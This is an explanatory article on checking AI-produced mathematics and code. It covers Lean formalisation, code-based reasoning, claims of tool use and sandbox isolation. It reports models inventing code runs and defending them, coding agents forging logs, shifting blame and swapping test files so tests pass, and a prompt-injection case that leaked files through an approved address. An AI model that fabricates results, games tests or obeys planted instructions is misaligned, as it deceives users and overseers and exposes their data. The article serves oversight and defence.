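Training rewards the network for proofs that Lean accepts, just as DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess and Go from the results of its games. A proof has to cover every case of the theorem, whereas a program can pass a handful of tests without doing its task. Software translated millions of problems into Lean for training. Even a mistranslated problem is useful practice, because the network can try to prove or disprove the resulting statement.

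People translated the 2024 Olympiad questions by hand, because a mistranslation would have meant solving the wrong problem. DeepMind's 2025 paper in *Nature* reports that AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry, including the hardest in the competition. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem, and together the two systems reached the score of a silver medallist. The solutions took days of computation, much longer than the contestants had. For the hardest problems, AlphaProof generated many variants and trained on them before it found a proof.

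In July 2025, OpenAI and DeepMind reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad with models that wrote their proofs in ordinary language, which people had to mark. Around the same time, a contributor to the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* (2025) wrote that researchers had shifted from building a search around Lean to teaching language models to write Lean code directly and check each step as they went.

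### 722 manuscripts

OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, published in August 2026, presents ten results on previously unsolved problems, each with a Lean proof. The blogger thezvi quotes the company's account of the work in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. An internal version of Astra found the arguments, and people used the same model to turn them into manuscripts. The model then formalised the arguments, rewriting them in a language that software can check.

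Experts who read the manuscripts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. Lean cannot detect uncredited borrowing because it only checks whether a proof is valid.

On October 6, OpenAI released 722 more manuscripts, produced by an unreleased model and grouped into 372 families of related results. The model had attempted about 4,000 problems, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. The claims include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a well-known problem in theoretical computer science. OpenAI consulted an independent panel of mathematicians about the release, but the panel has not endorsed the results.

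Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results in OpenAI's published mathematical work have Lean proofs. For these, a mathematician still has to confirm that the theorem states the intended result and judge whether it is new and important. Without a Lean proof, someone also has to check every step of the argument. In February, OpenAI published unformalised attempts at ten research problems and acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that their correctness was hard to establish without expert review.

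OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts within a day. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) attributes this to a sign error that broke the central argument of one manuscript and a construction that two others relied on. Lean would not accept a proof that depended on a wrong sign. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, repairing proofs in some and correcting claims in others.

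Independent review has only begun, and the first opinions are mixed. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but expects some errors, possibly serious ones, and worries most about the proofs that Lean has not checked. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his field, number theory, and found seven relevant, only one of which had a Lean proof. The Harvard mathematician Michael Douglas called the release the start of a new era. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who found the manuscript on one of his favourite problems unintelligible.

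Formalising the remaining results may not take long. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that OpenAI's model spent about 88 hours on its disputed September solution to a problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, and that formalisation and verification took another 17 hours. If that ratio is typical, checking adds about a fifth to the time, which supports Cornell mathematician Alex Townsend's view that OpenAI should have released the verified manuscripts first.

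### A valid proof of the wrong theorem

Lean can accept a proof that doesn't establish what its author claims. In 1742 Christian Goldbach proposed what is now the best-known conjecture about prime numbers: every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Here is a proof with that name:

```lean
theorem goldbach (n : Nat) (even : n % 2 = 0) (big : n > 2) :
    ∃ p q : Nat, p + q = n :=
  ⟨0, n, Nat.zero_add n⟩
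```

The second line is the claim that some whole numbers *p* and *q* add up to *n*. The third line uses 0 and *n* to prove it. Lean accepts this because 0 + *n* equals *n*, but the statement leaves out the requirement that *p* and *q* be prime, so proving it does not prove Goldbach's conjecture.

It is easy to spot this omission and to notice that the proof never uses the assumption that *n* is even. A mistake in the definition of a technical term, several pages before the theorem, is much harder to find. Research mathematics also has no answer key to reveal a mistranslation, unlike Pan and colleagues' tests, so a low rate of reported errors may only mean that few people have looked.

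*Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026), by the software company noze, lists other ways a check can mislead. A model can add an axiom, a statement that Lean accepts without proof, and so assume the difficult part. A reader can catch this quickly because Lean has a command that lists the axioms a proof depends on. There is no similar command for checking whether a theorem means what the manuscript says.

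Olausson and colleagues reduced mistranslations by sampling ten translations of each problem and taking a majority vote on the prover's answers. Voting removes occasional slips but not repeated misreadings like the one in the pen-pal problem. Pan and colleagues suggest a separate component that scores how well the formulas represent the problem.

A more reliable method is to keep the model that writes the proof from writing the theorem statement. Lean's public leaderboard for AI systems works this way. People submit problems, reviewers examine each formal statement before adding it, and a program called comparator then verifies the solutions. The leaderboard favours problems that need mostly definitions from Mathlib, Lean's shared library, plus perhaps a page of additional setup, which reviewers can read closely. Open research problems often need many more new definitions, and someone who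 knows the field has to check each one.

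## Whether the program shows how the answer was reached

A proof that Lean accepts justifies the theorem it states, whoever wrote it. A Python program carries no such guarantee, but it looks like a record of the system's working, and people often treat it as one. They may have any of these claims in mind:

- **Cause.** The answer came from running the program.
- **Justification.** The program gives good reason to believe the answer.
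- **Explanation.** The program shows why the model chose this way of solving the problem.

Suppose the model answers the question about Olivia's bagels by writing `print(8)`, and the system reports whatever Python prints. This program produces the answer but doesn't justify it, because the model settled on 8 before any code ran. The full program justifies the answer by showing the calculation. Neither program shows whether the model worked out from the wording that it should multiply or copied the pattern of a similar problem in its training data.

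### What running the program guarantees

The idea that code makes a model's reasoning faithful comes largely from *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues, 2023). An explanation is faithful if it reflects how the system reached its answer. Ordinary chain of thought doesn't ensure this, because a model can write out a calculation and then state an answer that doesn't follow from it. Lyu and colleagues therefore divided the work much as PAL does. The model breaks the question into smaller ones in English and writes code for each, and an executor runs the code.

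In this design, the model never writes the final answer, so the answer can't differ from what the code computes. Anyone can check this by editing the program. For example, changing `price = 3` to `price = 4` leaves Olivia with $3 instead of $8.

Like PAL's guarantee of accuracy, this one doesn't cover the translation, which Lyu and colleagues acknowledged remains opaque. It also doesn't cover the English questions. These are only comments, so the program would still print 8 if one of them described the $15 as a tax.

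*Breaking the Chain* (2026) applied a similar editing test to eight models to measure whether their answers followed an intermediate structure, such as a trace of a program's steps. When the models wrote everything themselves, the answers often didn't follow the structure. Capable code models seemed to skip the trace and work out the answer directly from the program they had been given. When the models passed the structure to a tool instead, the gap between structure and answer nearly disappeared on all four sets of questions. This is roughly what one would expect, since a tool that computes the answer from the structure has no other input.

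Current products usually send the program's result back to the model, which weakens the guarantee that the answer comes from the program. *When to Trust Tools?* (2026) labels cases "Tool Ignored" when Python returns a correct result and the model still gives a wrong answer. Models also sometimes redo Python's calculations in text, as DeepSeek-R1 did. In both cases, the final answer may depend more on the model's text than on the program's output.

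A model can also make a tool call without really using the result. *CodeV* (2025) found that one earlier system for answering questions about images hardly ever used its tools faithfully. A model trained with rewards for faithful tool calls as well as right answers used its tools faithfully more often than other systems did, by more than 30 points in the most extreme case. Its accuracy was similar or better, so a test of accuracy alone could easily have missed the difference.

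### Right answers from programs with no working

Here is a program that causes the right answer without justifying it, adapted from Al-Khalili, Howell and Klakow (2025), in *Evaluating Grounded Reasoning by Code-Assisted LLMs for Mathematics*:

```python
def solution():
    x = 6  # lcm of 3 and 2
    return x
```

The lowest common multiple of 3 and 2 is 6, but the model worked that out or recalled it while writing the code, and Python only returned the number.

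Al-Khalili and colleagues had five models write programs for ASDiv, a set of school problems, and sorted the programs by how they reached an answer. They called a program grounded if it used a library function such as `math.lcm`, implemented such a function from scratch, or did simple arithmetic that suited the problem. They called it ungrounded if it searched by brute force, was disorganised, or, like the one above, contained no logic. They labelled 300 programs by hand and trained a small classifier to label the rest. The classifier agreed with the human labels 81% of the time.

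| Model | Ungrounded programs | Accuracy with a library call | Accuracy with brute force | Accuracy with no logic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 7% | 91.5% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14% | 90.5% | 77.7% | 85.7% |
| GPT-4 | 26% | 86.0% | 68.4% | 63.6% |
| StarCoder2 15B | 29% | 48.0% | 47.6% | 61.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43% | 35.7% | 53.7% | 57.5% |

Al-Khalili and colleagues don't report what share of the right answers came from ungrounded programs, but their figures imply roughly a fifth for GPT-4 and around half for Llama 3.1. The perfect scores for Qwen2.5 mean little because they come from very few programs.

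Al-Khalili and colleagues gave three of the models a harder set, MATH500, and the number of ungrounded programs about doubled. StarCoder2 was right 46.1% of the time when its program contained no logic and 10% of the time when its program called a library. They take this gap as a sign of memorised answers, but the model may instead write a bare answer mainly when the problem is easy for it. Some of GPT-4o-mini's programs without logic contained reasoning in comments, which Python does not run.

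An ungrounded program can still be sound, however. For example, a program can find the lowest common multiple of 3 and 2 by trying 1, 2, 3 and so on until it reaches a number that both divide. This method is slow, but it works for any pair and justifies its answer as well as `math.lcm` does. Grounded programs can also be wrong. Al-Khalili and colleagues examined 20 library-call programs by StarCoder2 and Llama 3.1 to explain the low scores, and found that 18 used the wrong mathematical concept. A reader who knows the mathematics can at least see that mistake in the code, whereas a program that only states `x = 6` shows no working to check.

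### A search that stops too soon

A brute-force search justifies an answer only if it covers every case that matters. *From Proof to Program*, by Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, gives an example of a search that doesn't. The problem asks for every set of six consecutive positive whole numbers that can be split into three pairs so that the products of two pairs add up to the product of the third. Gemini 2.5 Flash worked through a few cases algebraically and found that the numbers from 6 to 11 work, because 6 × 9 + 7 × 8 = 10 × 11. It then ran a Python script that tried every way of pairing the numbers, for each starting number up to some limit. The script also found 1 to 6 and 2 to 7, and the model concluded that there were no other sets, although the script had not checked starting numbers above the limit.

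The answer is right, but the script can't rule out a set beyond its limit. One more step would have done so. If *n* is the smallest of the six numbers, no pair has a product larger than (*n* + 4)(*n* + 5), and the other two products add up to at least *n*(*n* + 3) + (*n* + 1)(*n* + 2). That sum minus that product is

*n*² − 3*n* − 18 = (*n* − 6)(*n* + 3)

which is positive for every *n* above 6. No set that starts above 6 can work, which leaves only six sets to check, and the script had checked them. The model had even written *n*² − 3*n* − 18 = 0 while solving one of its cases, without noticing what else it could prove.

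Fatahi Bayat and colleagues call this failure tool-induced myopia. The tool runs correctly, but access to it leads the model to narrow its reasoning to what the tool can compute. Using code for an exact calculation doesn't count as myopia if the model also gives the derivation the problem needs.

### Seven models with and without code

To measure the effect, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues built PYMATH, a set of 1,679 competition problems for which Python is helpful but not sufficient. GPT-5 picked the problems from four existing collections. In a small check, two human annotators both agreed with 76.2% of its choices, so some of the problems probably don't fit the description. The test set contains 1,000 of the problems, and the rest were kept for training.

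They ran seven models with and without the code interpreters that the models' own developers provide. Besides the accuracy of the final answers, they used three measures of the reasoning, which they applied only to solutions with right answers:

- **Missing steps** is the share of steps in a reference solution that don't appear in the model's solution, as judged by GPT-5.
- **Win rate** is how often GPT-5 prefers one version's solution to the other's, after scoring both for errors in logic, assumptions, strategy and calculation.
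- **Step score** comes from a smaller model, trained on about 800,000 marked steps, that judges whether each step is correct.

| Model | Accuracy, text | Accuracy, code | Missing steps, text | Missing steps, code | Comparisons won with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 30.0% | 28.7% | 45.7% | 49.9% | 41.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 24.6% | 27.0% | 48.1% | 49.9% | 45.6% |
| o4-mini | 45.1% | 64.4% | 45.5% | 47.6% | 50.9% |
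| GPT-5 | 67.5% | 71.9% | 38.8% | 43.8% | 44.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 24.3% | 25.1% | 54.2% | 56.6% | 47.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.4% | 45.7% | 40.2% | 40.9% | 45.4% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 28.0% | 40.5% | 50.9% | 52.8% | 58.6% |
| **Average** | **37.8%** | **43.3%** | **46.2%** | **48.8%** | **47.6%** |

Every model left out more steps when it had code, though the average increase was only 2.6 points. The average step score fell from 76.7% to 71.1%. With code, the models made fewer arithmetic mistakes but more errors in logic, assumptions and strategy.

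*From Proof to Program* states in its summary that text-only models win up to 41.5% more often. That figure is the relative difference for one model, GPT-4.1-mini, which won 58.6% of the comparisons without code and 41.4% with it (58.6 ÷ 41.4 = 1.415), a gap of about 17 percentage points. Averaged over all seven models, the text-only versions won 52.4% to 47.6%.

For two models, o4-mini and Claude Opus 4, the judge preferred the reasoning with code more often than the reasoning without it. These models also gained the most accuracy from code, 19.3 and 12.5 points respectively. This pattern fits poorly with the theory that computation displaces reasoning. Both models' step scores fell, Claude Opus 4's from 77.9% to 57.8%, but the step score is hard to trust because GPT-5, the most accurate model in the test, got the lowest scores and GPT-4.1-mini the highest.

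GPT-5's judgements also have limits. A correct solution can appear to skip steps because it follows a different route from the reference, and people did not check the comparisons on a large scale. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues read 70 solutions and found myopia in 54.3% of them, but these were the ten most suspicious from each model, so the figure doesn't show how common myopia is among correct answers in general.

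They also found that the reasoning got worse as the number of tool calls rose, and they infer that relying more on tools deepens the problem. Harder problems could produce the same pattern, since a model probably calls the interpreter more often on them and would also write worse solutions. They ruled out longer or more complicated code as the cause. Ruling out difficulty would require varying the number of calls a model may make on the same problems.

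### Teaching a model to write the derivation

Fatahi Bayat and colleagues tried two remedies on GPT-4.1. The simpler one was an added sentence in the prompt telling the model to treat code and its results only as hints and to derive the solution mathematically. The judge preferred these solutions to the model's usual solutions with code 52.7% of the time, but accuracy fell from 27.0% to 25.1%, nearly as low as with text alone.

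The other remedy was direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the better one of each pair more likely. Both solutions in a pair had the same results, but one came from the prompt that asked for a derivation, and in the other the model had replaced part of the reasoning with appeals to what the code returned. After this training, missing steps fell from 49.9% to 46.6%, and the judge preferred the new solutions 58.2% of the time. Accuracy rose by only 0.6 percentage points, and the step score fell from 85.9% to 83.3%.

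The trained model gives a reader better reasons to believe its answers, but the derivation may not be how the model found them. It could find 110 by running a search and then write an argument for 110, as a student might after looking up the answer.

### Runs that never happened

A model can also claim to have run code when it hasn't. In April 2025, the research lab Transluce published *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model*, which describes tests in which an OpenAI reasoning model had no way to run code. The model often claimed to have run Python anyway, and defended the claim when challenged. In one conversation, it gave a user a supposedly prime number that it said it had tested. When the user pointed out that the number wasn't prime, the model blamed a copying mistake. In another, it said it had done a calculation on a laptop outside ChatGPT.

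Transluce suggested that one cause could be the model's lack of access to its reasoning from earlier turns. It would then have no record to consult when asked how it had got a number, and a made-up Python session would be a plausible continuation of the conversation. According to OpenAI's system card, the released version of o3 could run Python, so Transluce's results don't show how often its users received false claims.

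The result alone doesn't show whether the model ran the program, because models are good at predicting what a program will print. In *Demystifying Errors in LLM Reasoning Traces*, Abdollahi, Tasnia and colleagues (2025) gave four reasoning models 427 programs with 12 inputs each and asked for the outputs without running anything. The models were right 85% to 98% of the time. A claim such as "I ran it and got 8" can therefore be false even when the program would print 8.

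Models have continued to invent runs since. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) searched the responses of eight model set-ups for claims that a computer had run a calculation and returned a result. Of the 26 responses flagged, two automated annotators classed ten as false claims of a completed run and the rest as honest statements, such as a plan to run something or a calculation by hand. Two experts then compared the ten with the code that the harness had actually executed and its output when rerun, and confirmed that all were fabricated. The search looked only for certain wording and ignored the models' reasoning, so it may have missed others.

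Coding agents make similar claims about other actions. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) counts 86 cases in which an assistant claimed without evidence to have done or investigated something, and 53 in which it forged evidence, such as a terminal log. One agent kept insisting it had undone an unauthorised configuration change when it hadn't. Another caused a crash, then shifted the blame by producing a false history of code changes.

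These are counts of known cases and don't give a rate. *Goal-Autopilot* (2026), which tests agents that work unattended, reports that 25.05% of ordinary runs ended in fabricated success, compared with 0.95% under a system built to prevent it. But the instructions for repeating the tests name only models from 2024, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) covers newer coding agents, but it leaves most of its eight models' claims of successful checking unaudited or unresolved, so it gives no overall rate of false claims. Later systems evidently still invent runs, but how often the strongest current models do so is unknown.

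### Checking a claim against the log

A log of tool calls can settle whether a run took place. Suppose a model says that it ran a program over Olivia's 50 receipts and got a total of $412.60. A reviewer can check this as follows:

1. Look in the log for a call to the interpreter before the model made the claim. If the log covers every way the model could run code and contains no call, the claim is false.
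2. Read the code that the interpreter received. It may differ from the code in the answer.
3. Compare the recorded output with $412.60, in case the model miscopied it.
4. Run the code again on the same receipts. If the program doesn't depend on chance or on the time of day, it should return the same total.

The harness must write this log, and the model must not be able to edit it. A terminal session in the model's answer is only text the model generated, and it can look entirely convincing, as the forged logs show.

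Software can do part of this check. *PEN-STACK* (2026) gives models tools for planning changes to genomes and compares every number in a finished plan with the recorded tool results. In one test, models from three families passed on all four goals. However, a plan with no numbers also passes, even if the model never called a tool. In a larger test with 40 goals, one model called the tools on 38 of them. Of the 240 pieces of information that the plans required, tool calls supplied 142 values, identified 59 as unknown and left 39 unaddressed. Passing the check therefore shows that the numbers came from the tools, but not that the plan is complete or that the model asked the tools the right questions.

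An accurate log can also mislead. *Knowing When to Stop* describes a coding agent that replaced a file called `conftest.py`, which Python's usual testing software loads before it runs any tests. The tests then ran on substituted code instead of the code that needed repair. The log would correctly show that the tests ran, even if the original code was still broken. To catch this, a reviewer has to check which files the agent changed and what the tests loaded.

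### What stays hidden

In the problem about six consecutive numbers, the code shows how far the script searched, the output lists the three sets it found, and the log confirms that the run came before the answer. A reviewer with all three can add the missing step and turn the search into a proof. But none of these records shows why the model stopped at the search. It may have treated the search as a proof, or it may have already had the answer from its training data and run a script that didn't affect it.

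Asking the model how it got the answer doesn't resolve this, as o3's story about the laptop shows. A reviewer can learn more by changing the problem. If a model returns `x = 6` for the lowest common multiple of 3 and 2, the reviewer can ask for the lowest common multiple of 84 and 90, which the model is less likely to have memorised. A correct program would show that the model can use the method, though not that it did so the first time.

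## Sandboxes that limit what generated code can do

A sandbox limits in advance the damage a program can do, whereas a log can only show afterwards that the program deleted a user's files. The sandbox's limits are the same whether the model made a mistake or someone manipulated the model's input to produce harmful code.

### Ordinary mistakes

Most of the harms need no attacker. Suppose Olivia asks a model to add up her receipts and clear away its temporary files, and it writes:

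```python
import os
total = 0
i = 0
while i < len(receipts):
    total += receipts[i]["amount"]
print(total)
for name in os.listdir("."):
    os.remove(name)
```

The loop never ends because nothing increases `i`. If the model fixes this, the program prints the total and then starts deleting everything in the folder, including the receipts. Python reports no error in either case.

Credentials can leak by accident too. In an example from Apache Magpie's *Secure agent setup*, an agent asked to set up access to GitHub reads a file of saved passwords to spare the user a step. The passwords are then in the model's context and can end up in its answer or in code that it publishes. Code can also contact outside systems without anyone intending harm, for instance by downloading an installation script that nobody has read. An attacker can cause any of these harms deliberately through prompt injection.

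### Which kernel answers

Every program makes system calls to the kernel, the core of an operating system, to open files, allocate memory and send network traffic. Types of isolation differ mainly in what handles those calls.

The lightest type is a restricted process. The code runs directly on the host, the machine that needs protecting, under rules that the host's kernel enforces. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes a sandbox of this type for Linux. The kernel refuses to open files outside the permitted folders, and a supervising program handles decisions that depend on details known only at run time, such as which address the code is trying to reach. Because the code shares the host's kernel and works among its real files, a missing rule exposes whatever it should have covered, and a kernel fault can expose the whole machine. Wang and Zheng don't claim to defend against kernel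 faults, and they recommend a small virtual machine where hostile users share hardware.

Sandlock adds about 5 milliseconds to the start of a command. Redis, a widely used database, handled 75,200 writes a second inside it and 75,500 without it. Checking each network message caused a larger slowdown, with a short exchange taking 55 microseconds instead of 20, but the added time is negligible beside a call to a language model. Wang and Zheng, who develop Sandlock, took these measurements on a single workstation.

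A container gives the code its own view of the files, processes and network, usually along with the libraries it needs. Containers on the same machine still share the host's kernel, so a kernel fault can let code in one container reach the host or the other containers. *Goldilocks Isolation* (Moore and Zenla, 2025) lists seven such escape vulnerabilities from 2022 to 2024. *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that advanced models can also reliably get out of commonly misconfigured containers when prompted to. Containers add little overhead, although Redis in Docker, the best-known container software, reached only about 76% of its unprotected speed in Wang and Zheng's test.

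gVisor puts a second kernel between the code and the host. This user-space kernel is an ordinary program that answers system calls itself and makes a smaller set of calls to the host. The host's kernel is still underneath, but the code can't call it directly, so an attacker would normally have to get through gVisor first. OpenAI chose gVisor for testing its Codex model, as *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) explains, because public programs may be malicious and generated ones are often wrong. A firewall blocked all connections except those the experiment needed.

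How much gVisor slows code down depends on what the code does. In Moore and Zenla's tests, a search for prime numbers ran practically as fast in gVisor as in Docker, since it makes few system calls. In a test with 10,000 requests to a web server, they report 220 milliseconds for gVisor and 15 for Docker.

A small virtual machine, such as one run by Firecracker, has its own complete kernel and a minimal set of simulated devices. It shares the host's hardware and virtualisation software. Code that exploits a fault in the virtual machine's kernel gains control only of that machine, and needs a second fault, in the virtualisation software, to reach the host. On Linux, part of that software belongs to the host's kernel, so the host's security still depends partly on its kernel. Firecracker ran the prime-number test at half Docker's speed, which Moore and Zenla attribute to how their set-up used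 its four virtual processors, but it started new processes faster than Docker did.

WebAssembly is a compact instruction format first made for web browsers. The software that runs it gives a program only a block of memory, so the program can't open a file or a connection unless the host supplies a function for it. But that software usually runs inside one of the host's own processes, so a fault in it can expose everything that process can reach. *Mewz* (2024) adds another barrier by running WebAssembly on a unikernel, a kernel built for a single program. WebAssembly doesn't need to start an operating system, but it can't run ordinary compiled software without changes. Many Python libraries contain compiled code and need a special version, which limits what a model's program can import.

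### Milliseconds and minutes

| Isolation | Shared with the host | Start-up, Wang and Zheng | Start-up, Moore and Zenla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted process (Sandlock) | Kernel, permitted files and network | 6 ms | – |
| Container (Docker) | Kernel | about 300 ms | 572 ms |
| User-space kernel (gVisor) | Kernel, reached through gVisor | about 200 ms | 684 ms |
| Small virtual machine (Firecracker) | Hardware and virtualisation software | about 100 ms | 2,422 ms |

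Firecracker is the fastest of the last three in one column but the slowest in the other. Moore and Zenla timed everything up to a running container inside the virtual machine, while the 100-millisecond figure probably covers only starting the machine itself. They also work for Edera, which sells a competing system. In *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025), an ordinary virtual machine took about 6.5 seconds to start.

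*A Fresh Look at the Architecture and Performance of Contemporary Isolation Platforms* (2021) measured how much of the host kernel's code each type of sandbox used, and the results did not follow the ranking by strength. Containers used almost the least, and Kata, which wraps containers in virtual machines, did no better than ordinary containers. However, this measures how much code could contain a fault, not how many separate faults an attacker would need. A virtual machine's advantage is that an attacker needs more of them.

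Start-up time matters most when an agent runs many short commands. Starting a new Docker container for each of fifty commands would take about 29 seconds in total at the speed Moore and Zenla report, compared with 0.3 seconds for Sandlock. Keeping one container open for the whole session avoids most of this delay, but anything one program leaves behind can then affect the next.

Loading libraries and data also takes time. *Readie* (2026) deals with this by preparing snapshots that already have common packages in memory. When a script arrives, the system picks the smallest snapshot that contains most of what the script needs and makes an isolated copy of it. In a test on 15,000 scripts, this reduced both start-up and total time.

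Users usually wait longer for the model than for the sandbox. *Airlock* (2026) reports that its protection raised the computing time of an agent's tasks, excluding the model and remote services, by 33%, from 15.5 to 20.7 seconds. The agent's response time rose by only 7%, from 85.7 to 91.4 seconds, because model calls took up over 70% of it. On that evidence, speed is a weak reason to leave an agent unprotected, although a service that runs millions of short programs still has to pay for the extra computing.

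### Limits on top of isolation

Code in a perfectly isolated virtual machine can still loop endlessly, or send the machine's files to outsiders if it has a network connection, so sandboxes need further limits.

A time limit ends the loop in Olivia's program. *Code-A1* (2026) puts a timer around each generated function so that one endless loop doesn't hold up the testing of the rest. Limits on memory, disk space and the number of processes stop a program from using up the machine's resources. On Linux, the kernel can enforce these limits through a feature called cgroups. Sandlock works without cgroups, and its supervisor adds up the memory a program requests. Wang and Zheng consider this enough for buggy code but weaker against code designed to evade the count.

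File rules set what a program can read and write. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, its desktop agent, Claude Cowork, can open a folder as read-only, read-write, or read-write without deletion. Even without permission to delete, a program that can write to a file can replace its contents. A link inside a permitted folder can also point to a file outside it, so the sandbox has to work out where the link leads before it checks the rule.

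Sandlock can also record a program's changes separately from the original files, so the user can inspect the changes before keeping or discarding them. This would have saved Olivia's receipts. Network traffic can't be undone this way, because nobody can recall a message once it is sent.

Credentials are safest when they never enter the sandbox. Cowork keeps the user's passwords and keys in the host's secure store and gives the virtual machine a token instead. The token is a temporary key with limited rights that Anthropic can cancel separately. Its short life limits how long a thief could use it, but code in the sandbox can still misuse it while the session lasts.

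Software outside the sandbox should write the log, for the same reason that a model must not be able to edit its record of tool calls. Strong isolation can make outside monitoring harder. Companies' security software could not monitor activity inside Cowork's virtual machine. Anthropic currently lets administrators collect event logs afterwards, but this does not replace real-time monitoring. In Airlock, keeping a ledger of the agent's actions added another 4% to response times.

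### What an approved address permits

An allowlist names the network addresses that code can contact, and the sandbox blocks all others. Anthropic describes how data got out of Cowork through an address on its list:

1. Someone placed a file in the user's folder with hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's own Anthropic account.
2. Following the instructions, Claude read other files in the folder and sent them to Anthropic's file storage service, using the attacker's key.
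3. The sandbox checked the destination. Cowork can't work without contacting Anthropic, so the address was on the list and the traffic passed.
4. The files arrived in the attacker's account.

The virtual machine's isolation had worked, and the user's own credentials had stayed outside it. Anthropic concluded that an allowlist is better understood as a "capability grant", because approving an address permits everything that anyone can do there. Its engineers added a check inside the virtual machine that accepts only requests carrying that machine's own session token.

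An allowlist can grow quickly. GitLab, a company that hosts software projects, offers agents to work on them. By default, its sandbox permits connections to the local machine, the customer's GitLab site and the service that runs the agents. A single setting adds well over 100 other addresses for downloading packages and development tools. GitLab's *Remote execution environment sandbox* warns that code could use these addresses to take data out. They include GitHub and Amazon's S3 storage, where an attacker can easily open an account.

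An approved service can also come under an attacker's control. InfoQ (2026) notes that the allowlist then becomes a bridge out of the sandbox.

Sandlock can apply narrower rules to web traffic, such as allowing downloads from one part of a site but no uploads. It can inspect encrypted traffic only if the program trusts a certificate that the sandbox supplies. A program can still leak data when only downloads are allowed, because the site's owner can read Olivia's total from a request for a page called `total-412-60`.

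Splitting the work between two programs can avoid the conflict. If some of Olivia's receipts are in euros, one program could fetch the exchange rate without access to the receipts, then pass it to a second program that reads the receipts but has no network connection. Wang and Zheng support this by giving each stage its own sandbox. They point out that the developer still has to divide the task sensibly, and that a compromised first stage could pass on misleading data, such as a false exchange rate.

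### When the sandbox can't start

GitLab's sandbox depends on a program called Anthropic Sandbox Runtime. If that program is missing or lacks the system permissions to create the sandbox, GitLab by default runs the job anyway. The network rules then no longer apply, so the code can contact any address that the machine running it can reach. A warning appears in the job's log, but an agent may well finish before anyone reads it.

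By default, flows run even when the sandbox is unavailable, which engineers call failing open. An administrator can tick a box labelled "Don't run flows when the sandbox is unavailable" to make the job fail instead, which is called failing closed. Individual projects can't switch this requirement off.

The stricter setting checks only that a command with the right name is present. A project that supplies its own software image or set-up script controls what that command does, so the command may not sandbox anything. GitLab also runs the project's set-up script outside the sandbox, where the script can use the access tokens of the person who started the job, and recommends requiring approval for changes to the file that contains the script. A firewall on the host would protect against both a missing sandbox and a fake one, because it doesn't depend on anything inside the job.

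A system that fails open runs code unprotected when its sandbox breaks, so people can keep working. The first version of Anthropic's Cowork ran the whole agent inside a virtual machine, so the product was unusable whenever the virtual machine failed to start. Anthropic's engineers then moved the harness's main loop outside and left code execution inside. If the virtual machine fails now, no code runs in it, but Claude can still answer and help find the fault. This seems a better compromise than running the code unprotected, at least for a product where someone is waiting for the answer.

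Sandlock also fails closed. It refuses to run on a version of Linux that lacks the protections it needs, and it denies any action that it can't check safely.

### 1,260 requests to use too much

Developers can test the limits on time, memory and disk by asking a model to exceed them. *Running in CIRCLE?* (Chua, 2025) tested seven OpenAI and Google models this way, with the code running on the providers' own systems. CIRCLE contains 60 direct prompts, such as one to encode and decode a large array repeatedly until 90 to 150 seconds have passed. It also contains 1,200 indirect prompts, which combine each of 20 introductions with each of 60 other tasks that have a harmless-sounding purpose, such as creating a million data objects to help tune a company's servers.

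GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, sorted the responses into six outcomes. The three that bear most on safety are these:

| Model | Refused | Ran the task | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1.6% | 16.4% | 28.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview | 4.0% | 20.3% | 53.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | 4.8% | 19.8% | 65.1% |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 1.0% | 40.5% | 20.9% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 1.6% | 38.2% | 14.8% |
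| GPT-4.1 | 0.5% | 43.7% | 17.0% |
| o4-mini | 7.1% | 70.2% | 12.2% |

In the remaining cases, the model offered a safer task, asked a question or wrote code that didn't do what the prompt asked. Refusals were rare everywhere, so a provider could not have relied on these 2025 models to protect its machines.

The results are much weaker evidence of whether the machines were in danger. Chua kept the tasks within the usual limits of such sandboxes, about 1 to 2 gigabytes of memory and no network. Chua reads o4-mini's 70.2% as severe susceptibility, but a model that builds a 1.9-gigabyte array in a sandbox with room for it has done what the user asked. Timeouts are also ambiguous, because a program that Google stops at its 30-second limit has been contained. That limit probably explains much of the gap between the two providers.

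Chua also concludes that indirect wording weakens the models' defences. In the supporting figures, 25.0% of direct prompts and 16.0% of indirect prompts ran successfully, while 6.7% and 29.3% timed out. These figures appear to describe Gemini 2.0 Flash alone. The direct and indirect prompts also set different tasks, so the wording may not have caused the difference. *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026) adds that CIRCLE has a single author, who reports no measure of agreement between raters.

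### Testing the sandbox without the model

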